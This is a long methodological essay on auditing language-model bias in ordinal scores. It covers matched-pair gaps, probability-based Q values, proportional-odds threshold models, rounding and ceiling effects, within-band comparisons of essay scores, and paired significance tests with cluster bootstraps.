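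In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency patient descriptions that differed only in gender and first name, and asked for an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 differed between women and men by at most 2.4 percentage points for any model, but the two descriptions in a pair received different levels in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs.

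Young and Matthews attribute these changes to gender. Their baseline of 0.4 percent comes from rating 499 descriptions twice, but only with Gemini-3-Flash. For the other models, the study's "blind" condition can serve as a rough substitute. In that condition, they removed name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, which should leave both members of a pair with the same text.

| Model | Pairs that changed, full text | Pairs that changed, blind |
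|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

The last three models changed their answer about as often, or more often, when the two texts should have been identical, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero. The blind texts are an imperfect baseline, since a model may be less certain without the patient's age. Still, the number of changes is poor evidence of gender bias in these three models.

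The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. With the full text, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. In the blind condition the ratio was 1.00. So the model treated women differently, and an auditor who only counted the changed pairs would have missed it.

A dialect audit would need a separate baseline for each trait, because how often a model changes its answer to a repeated prompt can depend on the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who gave a clinical AI agent the same prompts again. Its decisions on escalation to intensive care changed in 2.2 percent of cases, and its decisions on caution with controlled drugs changed in 17.9 percent.

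Re-rating also doesn't measure how a model reacts to changes of wording in general. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent. In another experiment, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. For dialect, the equivalent of the paraphrase would be a second SAE version of each tweet, worded about as differently from the first as the AAVE version is.

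### The Q value

All of these measures use the printed score, but before printing it, the model computes a probability for every possible score. Suppose that for an SAE tweet the probabilities of a 2, a 3 and a 4 are 5, 60 and 35 percent, and that for its AAVE version they are 35, 60 and 5 percent. An auditor who takes the most likely score records a 3 for both. The pair falls on the diagonal of the table and adds nothing to any gap, although over many runs the SAE tweet would receive a 4 seven times as often as the AAVE version.

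Kondapally and colleagues capture such differences with the Q value, which they adapted from a measure by Hofmann and colleagues. For one trait and one score s, it is

Q(s) = average over all pairs of log[P_AAVE(s) / P_SAE(s)]

P is the probability that the model gives score s to a tweet. In the example, with natural logarithms, Q is +1.95 at score 2, zero at 3 and −1.95 at 4. A positive Q means that the score is more likely for AAVE, while a positive D(s) means that SAE received it more often, so a reader comparing the two heat maps has to reverse the signs in one of them.

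Q uses ratios, so an increase from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as one from 10 to 100 percent. A score that almost no text receives can therefore have a large Q.

Q also depends on how certain the model is. In an example with two pairs and only two possible scores, the SAE texts have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent in the first pair and 10 and 90 in the second, while both AAVE texts have 50 and 50. The average probability of each score is 50 percent for both dialects, so D should be zero. But Q is +0.51 at both scores, as if AAVE texts were more likely to receive each one. This could matter in the dialect study, where all three models repeated their scores less consistently for AAVE tweets.

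### The reported exceptions

For LLaMA-3.1-8B in single rating, Q was mostly positive at scores 1 and 2 for favourable traits such as intelligence and politeness, and negative at scores 4 and 5. The model was therefore more likely to give low ratings to AAVE tweets and high ratings to SAE tweets. Kondapally and colleagues list four values as exceptions to the stereotypes: +0.62 for politeness at score 2, +0.50 for articulation at score 1, −1.10 for stupidity at score 3 and −0.72 for rudeness at score 3.

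The first two values fit the main pattern. A 2 for politeness means only "a small level" of it, and a Q of +0.62 means that this low rating was typically about 1.9 times as likely for the AAVE tweet. The value therefore doesn't show a stronger association of AAVE with politeness, as the paper interprets it. Likewise, a 1 for articulation means that the tweet shows none.

The other two are harder to judge. A 3 for stupidity was typically about three times as likely for the SAE tweet. This would be an exception to the stereotype if the AAVE tweets instead had higher probabilities of a 1 or a 2, but it would fit the stereotype if they had higher probabilities of a 4 or a 5. In the counts, AAVE tweets received more 3s than SAE tweets, but this doesn't settle the question because the counts may cover other models.

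Without labels, DeepSeek-V3's Q values were mostly close to zero, yet its printed scores differed substantially between the dialects on most traits. Printed scores come from the probabilities, so large differences in the scores should normally appear in the probabilities too. Publishing the average probability of each score next to how often the model printed it would help to explain the mismatch.

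Another complication is that the prompt asks for all twelve traits in one answer. When the model scores laziness, the last trait, the eleven scores it has already written are in its context and affect the probabilities. Asking for one trait per prompt would avoid this.

### Votes, likeliest scores and full distributions

Kondapally and colleagues kept the majority vote of five runs, and Young and Matthews used the most likely score. Either choice can enlarge or hide a gap between groups. Suppose every text in a group has the same chance of getting a 4 and otherwise gets a 3. The table shows A's expected share of 4s minus B's, in percentage points.

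| Chance of a 4 | One run per text | Vote of five runs | Likeliest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 40% | 20 | 37 | 100 |
| A 40%, B 10% | 30 | 31 | 0 |

Taking the most likely score turns the smaller difference into the largest possible gap and removes the larger one. Averaging the probabilities avoids this. The average probability of a 4 across the texts is the share of 4s that single runs would produce on average. The auditor then subtracts as usual to get the level gaps, without the noise of a particular run.

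Research on models that grade other models' answers suggests that the discarded probabilities contain useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, checked four models against human preferences. The average of the score distribution identified the preferred answer more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied in 35 percent of cases, and comparing the averages identified the right answer in 69 percent of those ties. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the distribution usually worked better.

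Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that two different probability distributions can produce the same printed score. They also measured how often a model's separate ratings of two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them. Averaging over the distribution reduced the conflict rate from 23.32 to 14.89 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Their method also replaced the 5-point scale with a finer one, so the use of probabilities may not account for the whole reduction.

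These studies measure agreement and consistency rather than bias, which Yang and colleagues tested more directly. They swapped the gender in biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed only 0.7 percent more of the answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 38 percent. Most answers had such high probabilities that a shift of this size rarely changed them. It would matter more for borderline cases, or for a system that ranks people by probability.

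The average of a distribution hides its shape, just as an average rating does, so a score-by-score audit should keep all five probabilities.

### Models without published probabilities

Many providers reveal few probabilities or none. Yang and colleagues name Claude as a model that doesn't supply them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely options for the next piece of text. Several of these can express the same answer, for instance with and without a leading space, so the auditor has to add up their probabilities and divide by the total for all valid answers. Twenty options will usually cover the likely scores on a five-point scale, but an unlikely score may be missing, in which case the auditor can't compute Q.

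When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities from one run may also understate how much its score can vary. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking for an explanation first made the distribution much narrower. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Much of the uncertainty may then lie in which line of reasoning the model follows, and a single run includes only one.

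In both situations, the auditor can run each prompt several times and keep every score instead of taking a vote. Five runs give a poor estimate for a single text, since they miss a score with a 20 percent probability about a third of the time. Over 2,000 texts these errors largely average out, and the shares and level gaps become quite precise. Q remains a problem because a score that never appeared has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every count makes the calculation possible, but for rare scores the result depends mostly on the constant.

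## When gaps at some scores are evidence of uneven bias

Level gaps usually differ in size from score to score. In single rating, for example, Kondapally and colleagues found that AAVE's lead for incoherence was much larger at score 3 than at score 4. This difference alone does not show that the bias is concentrated at score 3, because a bias that acts evenly along the scale need not produce gaps of equal size.

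On a five-point scale, the gaps between the groups' shares can't all be the same size unless they are all zero. The gaps must sum to zero, and five nonzero gaps of the same size can't cancel because an odd number of them can't split equally into positive and negative. Any difference between the groups' shares therefore produces unequal gaps, so a reader who treats unequal gaps as evidence of uneven bias will find it in every biased model.

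### A hidden judgement cut at thresholds

To model an even bias, statisticians treat each rating as the result of a hidden judgement on a continuous scale. Four thresholds divide that scale into five scores, so a judgement between the third and fourth thresholds becomes a 4. An even bias shifts every judgement about one group by the same distance and leaves the thresholds in place. It therefore changes more ratings at thresholds with many judgements nearby than at thresholds with few.

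In the most common version, the judgements follow a logistic curve, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. The odds of scoring above a cut-off are the share of ratings above it divided by the share at or below it, and shifting the curve multiplies these odds by the same factor at every cut-off. Statisticians call this assumption proportional odds, and Peter McCullagh set out the standard model based on it in 1980.

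Suppose group B receives scores of 1 to 5 in 2, 8, 40, 45 and 5 percent of its ratings, and the bias makes group A's odds of scoring above each cut-off twice group B's. Half of B's ratings are above 3, so its odds of scoring above 3 are 1. A's odds are then 2, which means two thirds of its ratings are above 3.

| Cut-off | B above it | B's odds | A's odds | A above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 98% | 49 | 98 | 99.0% |
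| Above 2 | 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% |
| Above 3 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Above 4 | 5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 9.5% |

Subtracting each row's share from the one above it gives A's share at each score.

| Score | B | A | D(s), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 4.3% | −3.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 28.1% | −11.9 |
| 4 | 45% | 57.1% | +12.1 |
| 5 | 5% | 9.5% | +4.5 |

The gap at score 4 is twelve times the gap at score 1, although the bias is the same everywhere on the hidden scale. On that scale, B's judgements are centred on 0, the thresholds between scores are at −3.89, −2.20, 0 and 2.94, and every judgement about A is 0.69 higher than it would be for B. B's judgements are most common around 0, so this shift moves more ratings across the threshold there, from 3 to 4, than across any other.

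Whether or not a language model contains any such judgement, the threshold model is useful because it gives "even" a definite meaning. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related model to language models that rate comments for hate speech. In that model, a threshold is the point at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and the thresholds can be in the wrong order, so that "strongly agree" has a lower threshold than "agree". A score between two such thresholds is never the most likely one, which is a good reason to give its gap little weight.

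### Comparing the gaps with those an even effect predicts

An auditor should compare the observed gaps with those that proportional odds would produce, not with equal gaps. In the shifted example from the earlier sections, A's odds are between 1.59 and 2.11 times B's at the four cut-offs. Multiplying B's odds at each cut-off by 1.8, a rounded average of these ratios, gives the predictions below. Statistical software would estimate the common factor from all the ratings, but the average is close enough here.

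| Score | Observed gap | Predicted gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −5 | −6.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | −5 | −3.4 | −1.6 |
| 4 | +10 | +7.6 | +2.4 |
| 5 | +5 | +6.7 | −1.7 |

The observed gap at score 4 is twice as large as any other, but an even effect across scores would produce most of it. Only the remaining 2.4 points could be evidence that bias acts differently at that score.

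A shorter alternative is to report the odds ratio (A's odds divided by B's) at each cut-off. All four ratios are needed. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), a study of how mass shootings affect attitudes to gun control, points out that using one threshold to turn an ordered answer into a yes or no estimates only one of several possible effects.

| Example | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
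|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even effect, logistic curve | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Even effect, bell curve | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Shifted example | 2.11 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| Equal-mean example | 3.35 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The bell-curve row uses the same ratings for B and again shifts every judgement about A by one fixed distance, chosen to give an odds ratio of 2.0 at the middle cut-off. The ratios still vary by half, because a constant shift gives constant odds ratios only under the logistic curve. The auditor doesn't know which curve is right, so moderate variation among ratios above 1 is weak evidence of uneven bias.

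The equal-mean example is a much clearer case. A is more likely than B to score above 1 but less likely to score above 4. A constant effect would move every judgement about A in the same direction, which can't produce this pattern under any curve, because a higher judgement never lowers a rating.

Even so, the model may have no special tendency to give B's texts 1s and 5s. If the hidden judgements about both groups follow logistic curves with the same centre, but those about B are 1.7 times as spread out, that difference alone reproduces all of B's shares to within about a percentage point. The wider spread might mean that the model reacts more strongly to what B's texts contain, or just that its ratings of them are more erratic. Erratic ratings are plausible for dialect, because the models in the dialect study repeated their scores less consistently for AAVE tweets. Rating the same texts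 again would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Differential step functioning

Educational testing has an established method for effects that vary along a scale. Examiners who mark an answer from 0 to 4 can check whether students of equal ability from two groups have the same chance of passing each step. If the chances differ, the question shows differential step functioning. In the 2000s, Randall Penfield developed the usual methods for measuring it, including an odds ratio for each step. The effect may be similar at every step, appear at only one, or favour different groups at different steps, as in the equal-mean example.

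Whether bias counts as uneven can depend on how we define a step between scores. The cut-offs used so far compare all scores above a point with all scores at or below it. A step can also compare only neighbouring scores, such as the 4s with the 3s. In the worked example with doubled odds, the ratio is 2 at every cut-off, but the ratios for neighbouring scores are 1.05 from 1 to 2, 1.32 from 2 to 3, 1.81 from 3 to 4 and 1.50 from 4 to 5, so the bias is uneven only by the second definition. Cut-offs are the more natural choice for hiring or moderation, where a decision separates everything above a line from everything below it. An auditor who claims that bias is uneven should state which definition they used.

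*Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* (2016) uses a partial credit model, which compares neighbouring scores. In its example, 1,000 people answered eight five-category questions about striving for achievement. The method detected two questions that functioned differently by age and none that differed by gender. Auditors could apply it to a set of traits, treating each trait as a question, to find those where group membership changes the ratings in an unusual way.

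### Unequal outcomes and uneven judgement

Decisions use printed scores, so someone who misses an interview because of a cut-off has little reason to care whether the bias was even on a hidden scale. In the worked example, the bias is even on that scale, but the harm is concentrated at a cut-off of 4, which selects 67 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. A cut-off of 2 selects 99 percent of A and 98 percent of B.

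This is a good objection to dismissing uneven gaps, but it only supports a claim about outcomes. The shares are enough to establish that B loses most at a cut-off of 4. Claiming that the model's judgement is more biased when it decides between a 3 and a 4 also requires the comparison with an even effect. The distinction matters to a developer because an even bias calls for a correction of the same size throughout, while a bias at a single step might come from how the model interprets one label, such as "strongly and completely".

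*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gives a real example of a constant bias with uneven consequences. It examines reward models, which score answers from other language models, and finds that each one raises or lowers its scores by an amount that depends on the language. This amount cancels when a reward model compares two answers in the same language, so its accuracy on such comparisons can look good despite the bias. If answers must reach a fixed score to be accepted, the same bias can cause large differences in acceptance rates between languages.

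Subtracting each language's offset made the average scores equal. Of the remaining variation, 81.2 percent came from some items being harder than others in every language, and 18.8 percent came from items whose scores depended on the language. A single offset per language can't correct that 18.8 percent. It is also a kind of unevenness, but it occurs in particular texts, which can't be identified from a table of level gaps.

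### Interactions created by rounding

Researchers often want to know whether one effect depends on another, which is called an interaction. For example, dialect might matter more for women's texts than for men's, or more in side-by-side rating than in single rating. Rounding to whole scores can create an interaction in the scores when the hidden judgement has none.

Suppose a model's hidden judgement of a text is 3.3, which rounds to a rating of 3, and two identity signals each add 0.3. One signal raises the judgement to 3.6 and both raise it to 3.9, and each of these rounds to 4. Since either signal alone raises the rating by a full point, adding their effects would give a 5 for the text with both. The actual rating is 4, so the signals appear to weaken each other.

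In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misleads an audit. They had language models answer personality and mental-health questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas who differed in gender, caste, religion and other attributes. From the answers, they built artificial data in which every attribute kept its own effect but no two attributes interacted, so any combination of attributes that a statistical method flagged was a false alarm.

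With the artificial answers rounded to the four or five steps of the questionnaires, about 3 of the 738 combinations departed from the sum of their separate effects in an average data set. That is less than half a percent, but it was enough to make the statistical tests unreliable. The table shows the percentage of data sets in which each method flagged at least one combination.

| Method | Unrounded answers | Rounded answers |
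|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 20.0% |
| Separate regression for each question, robust errors | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate regression for each question, classical errors | 100% | 100% |

The two columns also differ in how Rahul and colleagues generated the random variation, so rounding may not explain the whole increase. Classical standard errors fail even without rounding, because they assume answers vary equally in every group.

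Rahul and colleagues describe the departures caused by rounding as real interactions on the answer scale. This is correct for outcomes, because a persona with both attributes does receive a different printed score from the one that adding the attributes' separate effects would give. But it would be wrong to infer that the model treats the combination specially.

### Gaps that shrink near the end of a scale

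The ends of a scale cause a similar problem when an auditor compares gaps between two conditions. In the worked example, A's odds are twice B's and the mean gap is 0.27 points. Suppose a new prompt makes the model more lenient, so that B receives scores of 1 to 5 in 1, 1, 2, 11 and 85 percent of its ratings. If A's odds are still twice B's at every cut-off, the mean gap is only 0.10 points. The auditor would report that the new prompt had removed more than 60 percent of the bias, but it only moved most ratings to the top score, where A has little room to be ahead.

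Survey researchers encounter this when many people choose the highest answer, because someone who picks 5 on a five-point scale may hold a stronger view than the scale can express. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalised AI-generated scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. To account for this limit, it repeated its analysis with a Tobit model, which treats an answer at the top of the scale as "at least this much" and one at the bottom as "at most this much".

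Few people chose the maximum on a question about their preferred budget for the US National Institutes of Health, and using a Tobit model hardly changed the estimated effect, from 0.12 to 0.13. In a second experiment, the scenarios increased the share of people at the maximum by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. An auditor of model ratings can guard against this ceiling effect in much the same way with a threshold model, which treats a 5 as any judgement above the highest threshold.

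*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows how results can change when a judge rarely gives the lowest score. Two language models scored the same conversations. One gave the control conversations an average of 0.289, while the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. The benchmark measures each chatbot by its score in the test conversations minus its score in the controls. Of 24 such differences, 1 was negative with the first judge and 8 were negative with the second. The reversals included both Claude models tested.

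*CoMPASS* attributes this to a floor effect. Replacing 0s with 1s would shrink the differences, but it can't by itself reverse a difference if the test conversations scored at least as high as the controls at every cut-off. The second judge probably also applied the instructions differently, and the paper suggests that a particular clause in them is the likely cause. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so the paper relies on the ranking and treats the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

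One safeguard is to check whether an interaction remains when the scale changes. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a case where accuracy rose from 17 to 62 percent on an easy test but only from 57 to 66 percent on real data. The gains differed by about 36 percentage points, and the difference stayed clearly positive when the study measured the gains in log-odds or as the fraction of remaining errors removed. The estimated share of the improvement that failed to carry over to real data was about 80 percent on the first two scales and 60 percent on the third. The interaction is therefore well established, although its size depends on the scale.

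Explanations based on the ends of the scale also need checking. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores affect a model's own ratings and found that its ratings fell. A ceiling could have produced this pattern, since ratings near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, and the falls did tend to be larger near the top. But ratings away from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.227 points (confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343). After adjustment for other factors, distance from the ceiling had almost no relation to the size of the change. The study concludes that the ceiling doesn't fully explain the falls.

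### Comparing texts of similar quality

So far, the two groups' texts have had the same content. Many audits use real essays or applications instead, and one group's texts may be better. Researchers in educational testing address this by comparing the groups within levels of a reference score, such as a grade from human examiners. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives a formula for questions with three or more possible scores. The formula subtracts one group's average score from the other's at each level of ability, then averages these differences, giving more weight to levels that contain more of the group under study.

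Comparing texts within levels of similar quality is useful for matched pairs too, because pooling very different texts can distort an odds ratio. Suppose half of B's texts have a 10 percent chance of scoring above 3 and the other half have a 90 percent chance. Doubling the odds for each of A's texts raises these chances to 18 and 95 percent. In the pooled ratings, 50 percent of B and 56 percent of A score above 3, an odds ratio of 1.3 rather than 2. If the texts' chances are more alike at another cut-off, the pooled ratio there will be closer to 2, so an effect that doubles the odds at every cut-off will look uneven.

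In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) applied such a comparison to 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages. A version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 other essays, scored the 12,100 in half-point steps up to 5. The public data don't include the human scores, only the band (low, medium or high) that ETS, which runs the test, assigned to each essay.

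Comparing the languages without separating essays by band would provide little evidence about bias, because ETS rated 61.2 percent of German speakers' essays high and only 17.1 percent of Japanese speakers'. Within each band, the model still gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Weighting the bands by the number of East Asian essays in each gives an overall gap of 0.31 points.

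This fairly steady offset produced opposite patterns of accuracy in the low and high bands. In the low band, the model agreed with ETS on 66.0 percent of East Asian essays and 48.3 percent of European ones, because it moved many European essays up to medium. In the high band, it agreed on 85.6 percent of German speakers' essays but only 51.6 percent of Japanese speakers', because it moved many of the Japanese speakers' essays down. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might mistake this single offset for two biases, one in favor of East Asian writers who write poorly and one against those who write well.

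Gayed also checked whether the offset came from how many of the fine-tuning essays each language group wrote. Korean speakers wrote 56 of these essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Unequal representation is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

It is harder to establish whether the offset is a bias. Gayed argues that it can't be due only to the groups' overall differences in proficiency, since it persists within bands, but acknowledges that the bands are coarse. Within the high band, European essays might deserve scores closer to 5 and East Asian essays scores closer to 4.

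By a rough calculation, the width of the bands could explain perhaps half of the gap at the top, but almost none of the gap at the bottom. ETS placed 7 percent of the European essays in the low band, 49 percent in the medium band and 43 percent in the high band, compared with 15, 63 and 22 percent of the East Asian essays. If the quality of each group's essays follows a bell curve that fits these figures, the European average is about half a point higher across all essays, but only about 0.02 points higher in the low band, 0.09 in the medium band and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the high band.

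Errors in the human scores could explain more. An essay that receives a low score partly through bad luck is usually better than its score indicates, and such essays are more common in a group that writes better on average. If random error made up 30 percent of the variation in ETS scores, essays with identical scores would still differ in true quality by about 0.15 points between the two groups, which is 30 percent of the half-point difference between their average scores. Together with the width of the bands, that could account for most of the gap in all three bands. The 30 percent is only an assumption, and the model may not pass on the full difference in quality to its scores. But the calculation shows that a gap within bands can come largely from overall proficiency.

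Gayed suggests obtaining the original ETS scores or having examiners rate a sample of the essays again. The original scores would remove the problem of wide bands. A second, independent rating would also show how much the examiners disagree, and so how unreliable the reference score can be.

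## Telling a real gap from noise

The comparisons so far have treated each group's shares as exact. Another sample of texts, or another run on the same texts, would give slightly different shares. Even a model that treats two groups alike will show a small gap at almost every score, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### One score in matched pairs

Suppose there are 1,000 matched pairs. In 90 of them, only A's text received a 5, and in 40, only B's text did. In the other 870, both texts received a 5 or neither did, so these pairs add nothing to the gap. The gap is (90 − 40) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points.

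McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses only the 130 pairs that differ. If the group made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. With b for the number of A-only pairs and c for the number of B-only pairs, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 49² / 130 ≈ 18.5

Chance would produce a value this large in only about 2 of 100,000 audits. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

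The p-value doesn't show how precise the gap is. For that, Huang, in *STAT 226 Lecture 27*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval, where n is the number of pairs:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the interval runs from 2.8 to 7.2 points. If A's texts received 150 ratings of 5 and B's received 100, an auditor who ignored the pairing would get a wider interval, from 2.1 to 7.9 points.

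The "− 1" in the test statistic is a continuity correction, which many textbooks recommend and which Gao and colleagues used in their hiring audit. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it. They calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the usual threshold, the rate should be close to 5 percent. It averaged 4.3 percent without the correction and 1.9 percent with it, so the corrected version is too strict and misses real differences. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gave a p-value of 0.033 without the correction and 0.055 with it. The correction hardly matters for 90 and 40 pairs, but it can determine whether a difference is significant at a score the model seldom gives.

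### All five scores at once

The Stuart-Maxwell test asks whether the two groups have the same shares across the whole scale. DescTools' *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, the manual page for a statistics program, describes it as an extension of McNemar's test to more than two categories. It leaves out one of the five gaps, because the other four determine it, and computes

X² = n dᵀV⁻¹d

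Here d is the list of the four remaining gaps, as fractions, and V describes how much they would vary by chance. The diagonal entry of V for a score is the share of pairs in which exactly one text received that score. The entry for two different scores is minus the share of pairs whose texts received those two scores, in either order. On a five-point scale, chance alone produces an X² above 9.5 in 5 percent of audits.

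For the 100 paired scores tabulated earlier, X² is 16.8 and the p-value is 0.002. Yet none of the five separate McNemar tests, here without the correction, is significant:

| Score | A only | B only | Gap, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | −5 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 19 | 9 | +10 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | +5 | 0.13 |

An auditor who only tested each score separately would conclude that 100 pairs were too few to show a difference. The joint test detects one because it combines the five weak results.

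When the two groups are unrelated texts, the auditor can use the ordinary chi-square test. For groups of equal size, its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts at each score, divided by the sum of those counts, then added up across all scores. On the paired example, the test gives a statistic of 5.4 and a p-value of 0.25, which is misleading because the test ignores the matching. Huang shows the same error with real data on the coffee brands 541 people bought on two occasions. The chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.16, while the paired test gives 0.015.

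*Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021) points out that the Stuart-Maxwell test ignores the order of the scores. If one group simply scores higher, a test that uses the order will usually detect the difference more easily. In the 100 pairs, A's text scored higher 37 times and B's 11 times, and treating those 48 pairs as coin flips gives a p-value of 0.0002. But that test would probably miss a difference in spread, as in the equal-mean example, so the auditor should decide beforehand which kind of difference matters.

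Like the level gaps, both paired tests can miss disagreements that cancel out. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules* (Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with an expert panel on 276 nodules, using a five-level risk scale. The panel gave the highest level to 27 nodules and the basic version of the AI system gave it to 26, but only seven nodules received it from both.

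### Five runs are not five texts

These tests assume that the pairs are independent, and five runs of the same pair are not. If a model always repeats its scores, running the 1,000 pairs five times turns the 90 and 40 into 450 and 200. The interval shrinks from 2.8–7.2 points to 4.0–6.0 points, although the extra runs add no new information.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports this problem in its own analysis. Its tests treated 8,830 responses as independent, but they came from only 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171. The usual correction divides the number of responses by

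1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is that correlation. With about 25 responses per prompt, the divisor is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. The published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, though the main effects kept their direction in a corrected analysis.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error. For a level gap, the auditor subtracts the fraction of runs in which B's text received the score from the fraction in which A's text did. If A's text received a 5 in three of five runs and B's in one of five, the difference for that pair is 0.4. The level gap is the average of these differences over all pairs, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs.

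McNemar's test extends in the same way. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with their relatives' on several questions per family, using a formula by Durkalski and colleagues. The formula squares the sum of the differences and divides by the sum of their squares. With one run per text, every difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the formula becomes McNemar's test without the continuity correction.

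Extra runs help, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Rerunning the model reduces only the first kind. In Miller's example with yes-or-no scores, a second run per question cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang found that varying answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions in paired comparisons between models. This is untested here for pairs of texts rated by one model, but an auditor can check it with a few repeated runs.

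### Resampling whole items

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues is a good model for calculating an interval. They had 24,024 pairs of profiles, but these came from only 6,006 job postings, with four pairs for each. Two pairs for the same posting might give similar results, so the researchers used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole postings:

1. Draw 6,006 postings at random from the original 6,006, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
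2. Keep all four pairs of every posting drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the 2,000 gaps.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured White names by 2.12 points, the interval was 1.82 to 2.43. The two profiles received different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, with 953 favouring the White name and 443 the Black name. Huang's formula, which treats all pairs as independent, gives the same interval to two decimals. The clustering therefore made almost no difference, probably because subtracting one profile's answer from the other's had already removed most of what pairs for the same posting shared. The bootstrap is still worth running, because it takes little computation and an auditor can't know in advance whether clustering will matter.

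A dialect audit could follow the same steps with tweets in place of postings. Each round would draw source tweets, keeping both versions, all runs and all twelve traits of each tweet together, and would produce a full table of 60 level gaps. The middle 95 percent of a cell's values across rounds would give that cell's interval.

The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that the method does not solve the problem of having few clusters, and that no single cutoff separates a safe number from an unsafe one. Vohra and Ravikiran combined 40 names with 12 base profiles in each field, which makes 480 texts but only 12 different applications. To check how much their results depended on any single profile or name, they left out each one in turn, and no main result moved by more than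 0.02 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and describe the answers as deterministic, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a fixed version of a model at temperature zero can still change its verdict on close cases. A bootstrap over postings allows for this instability even with one run per profile, because unstable answers make the pairs differ more from each other, which widens the interval.

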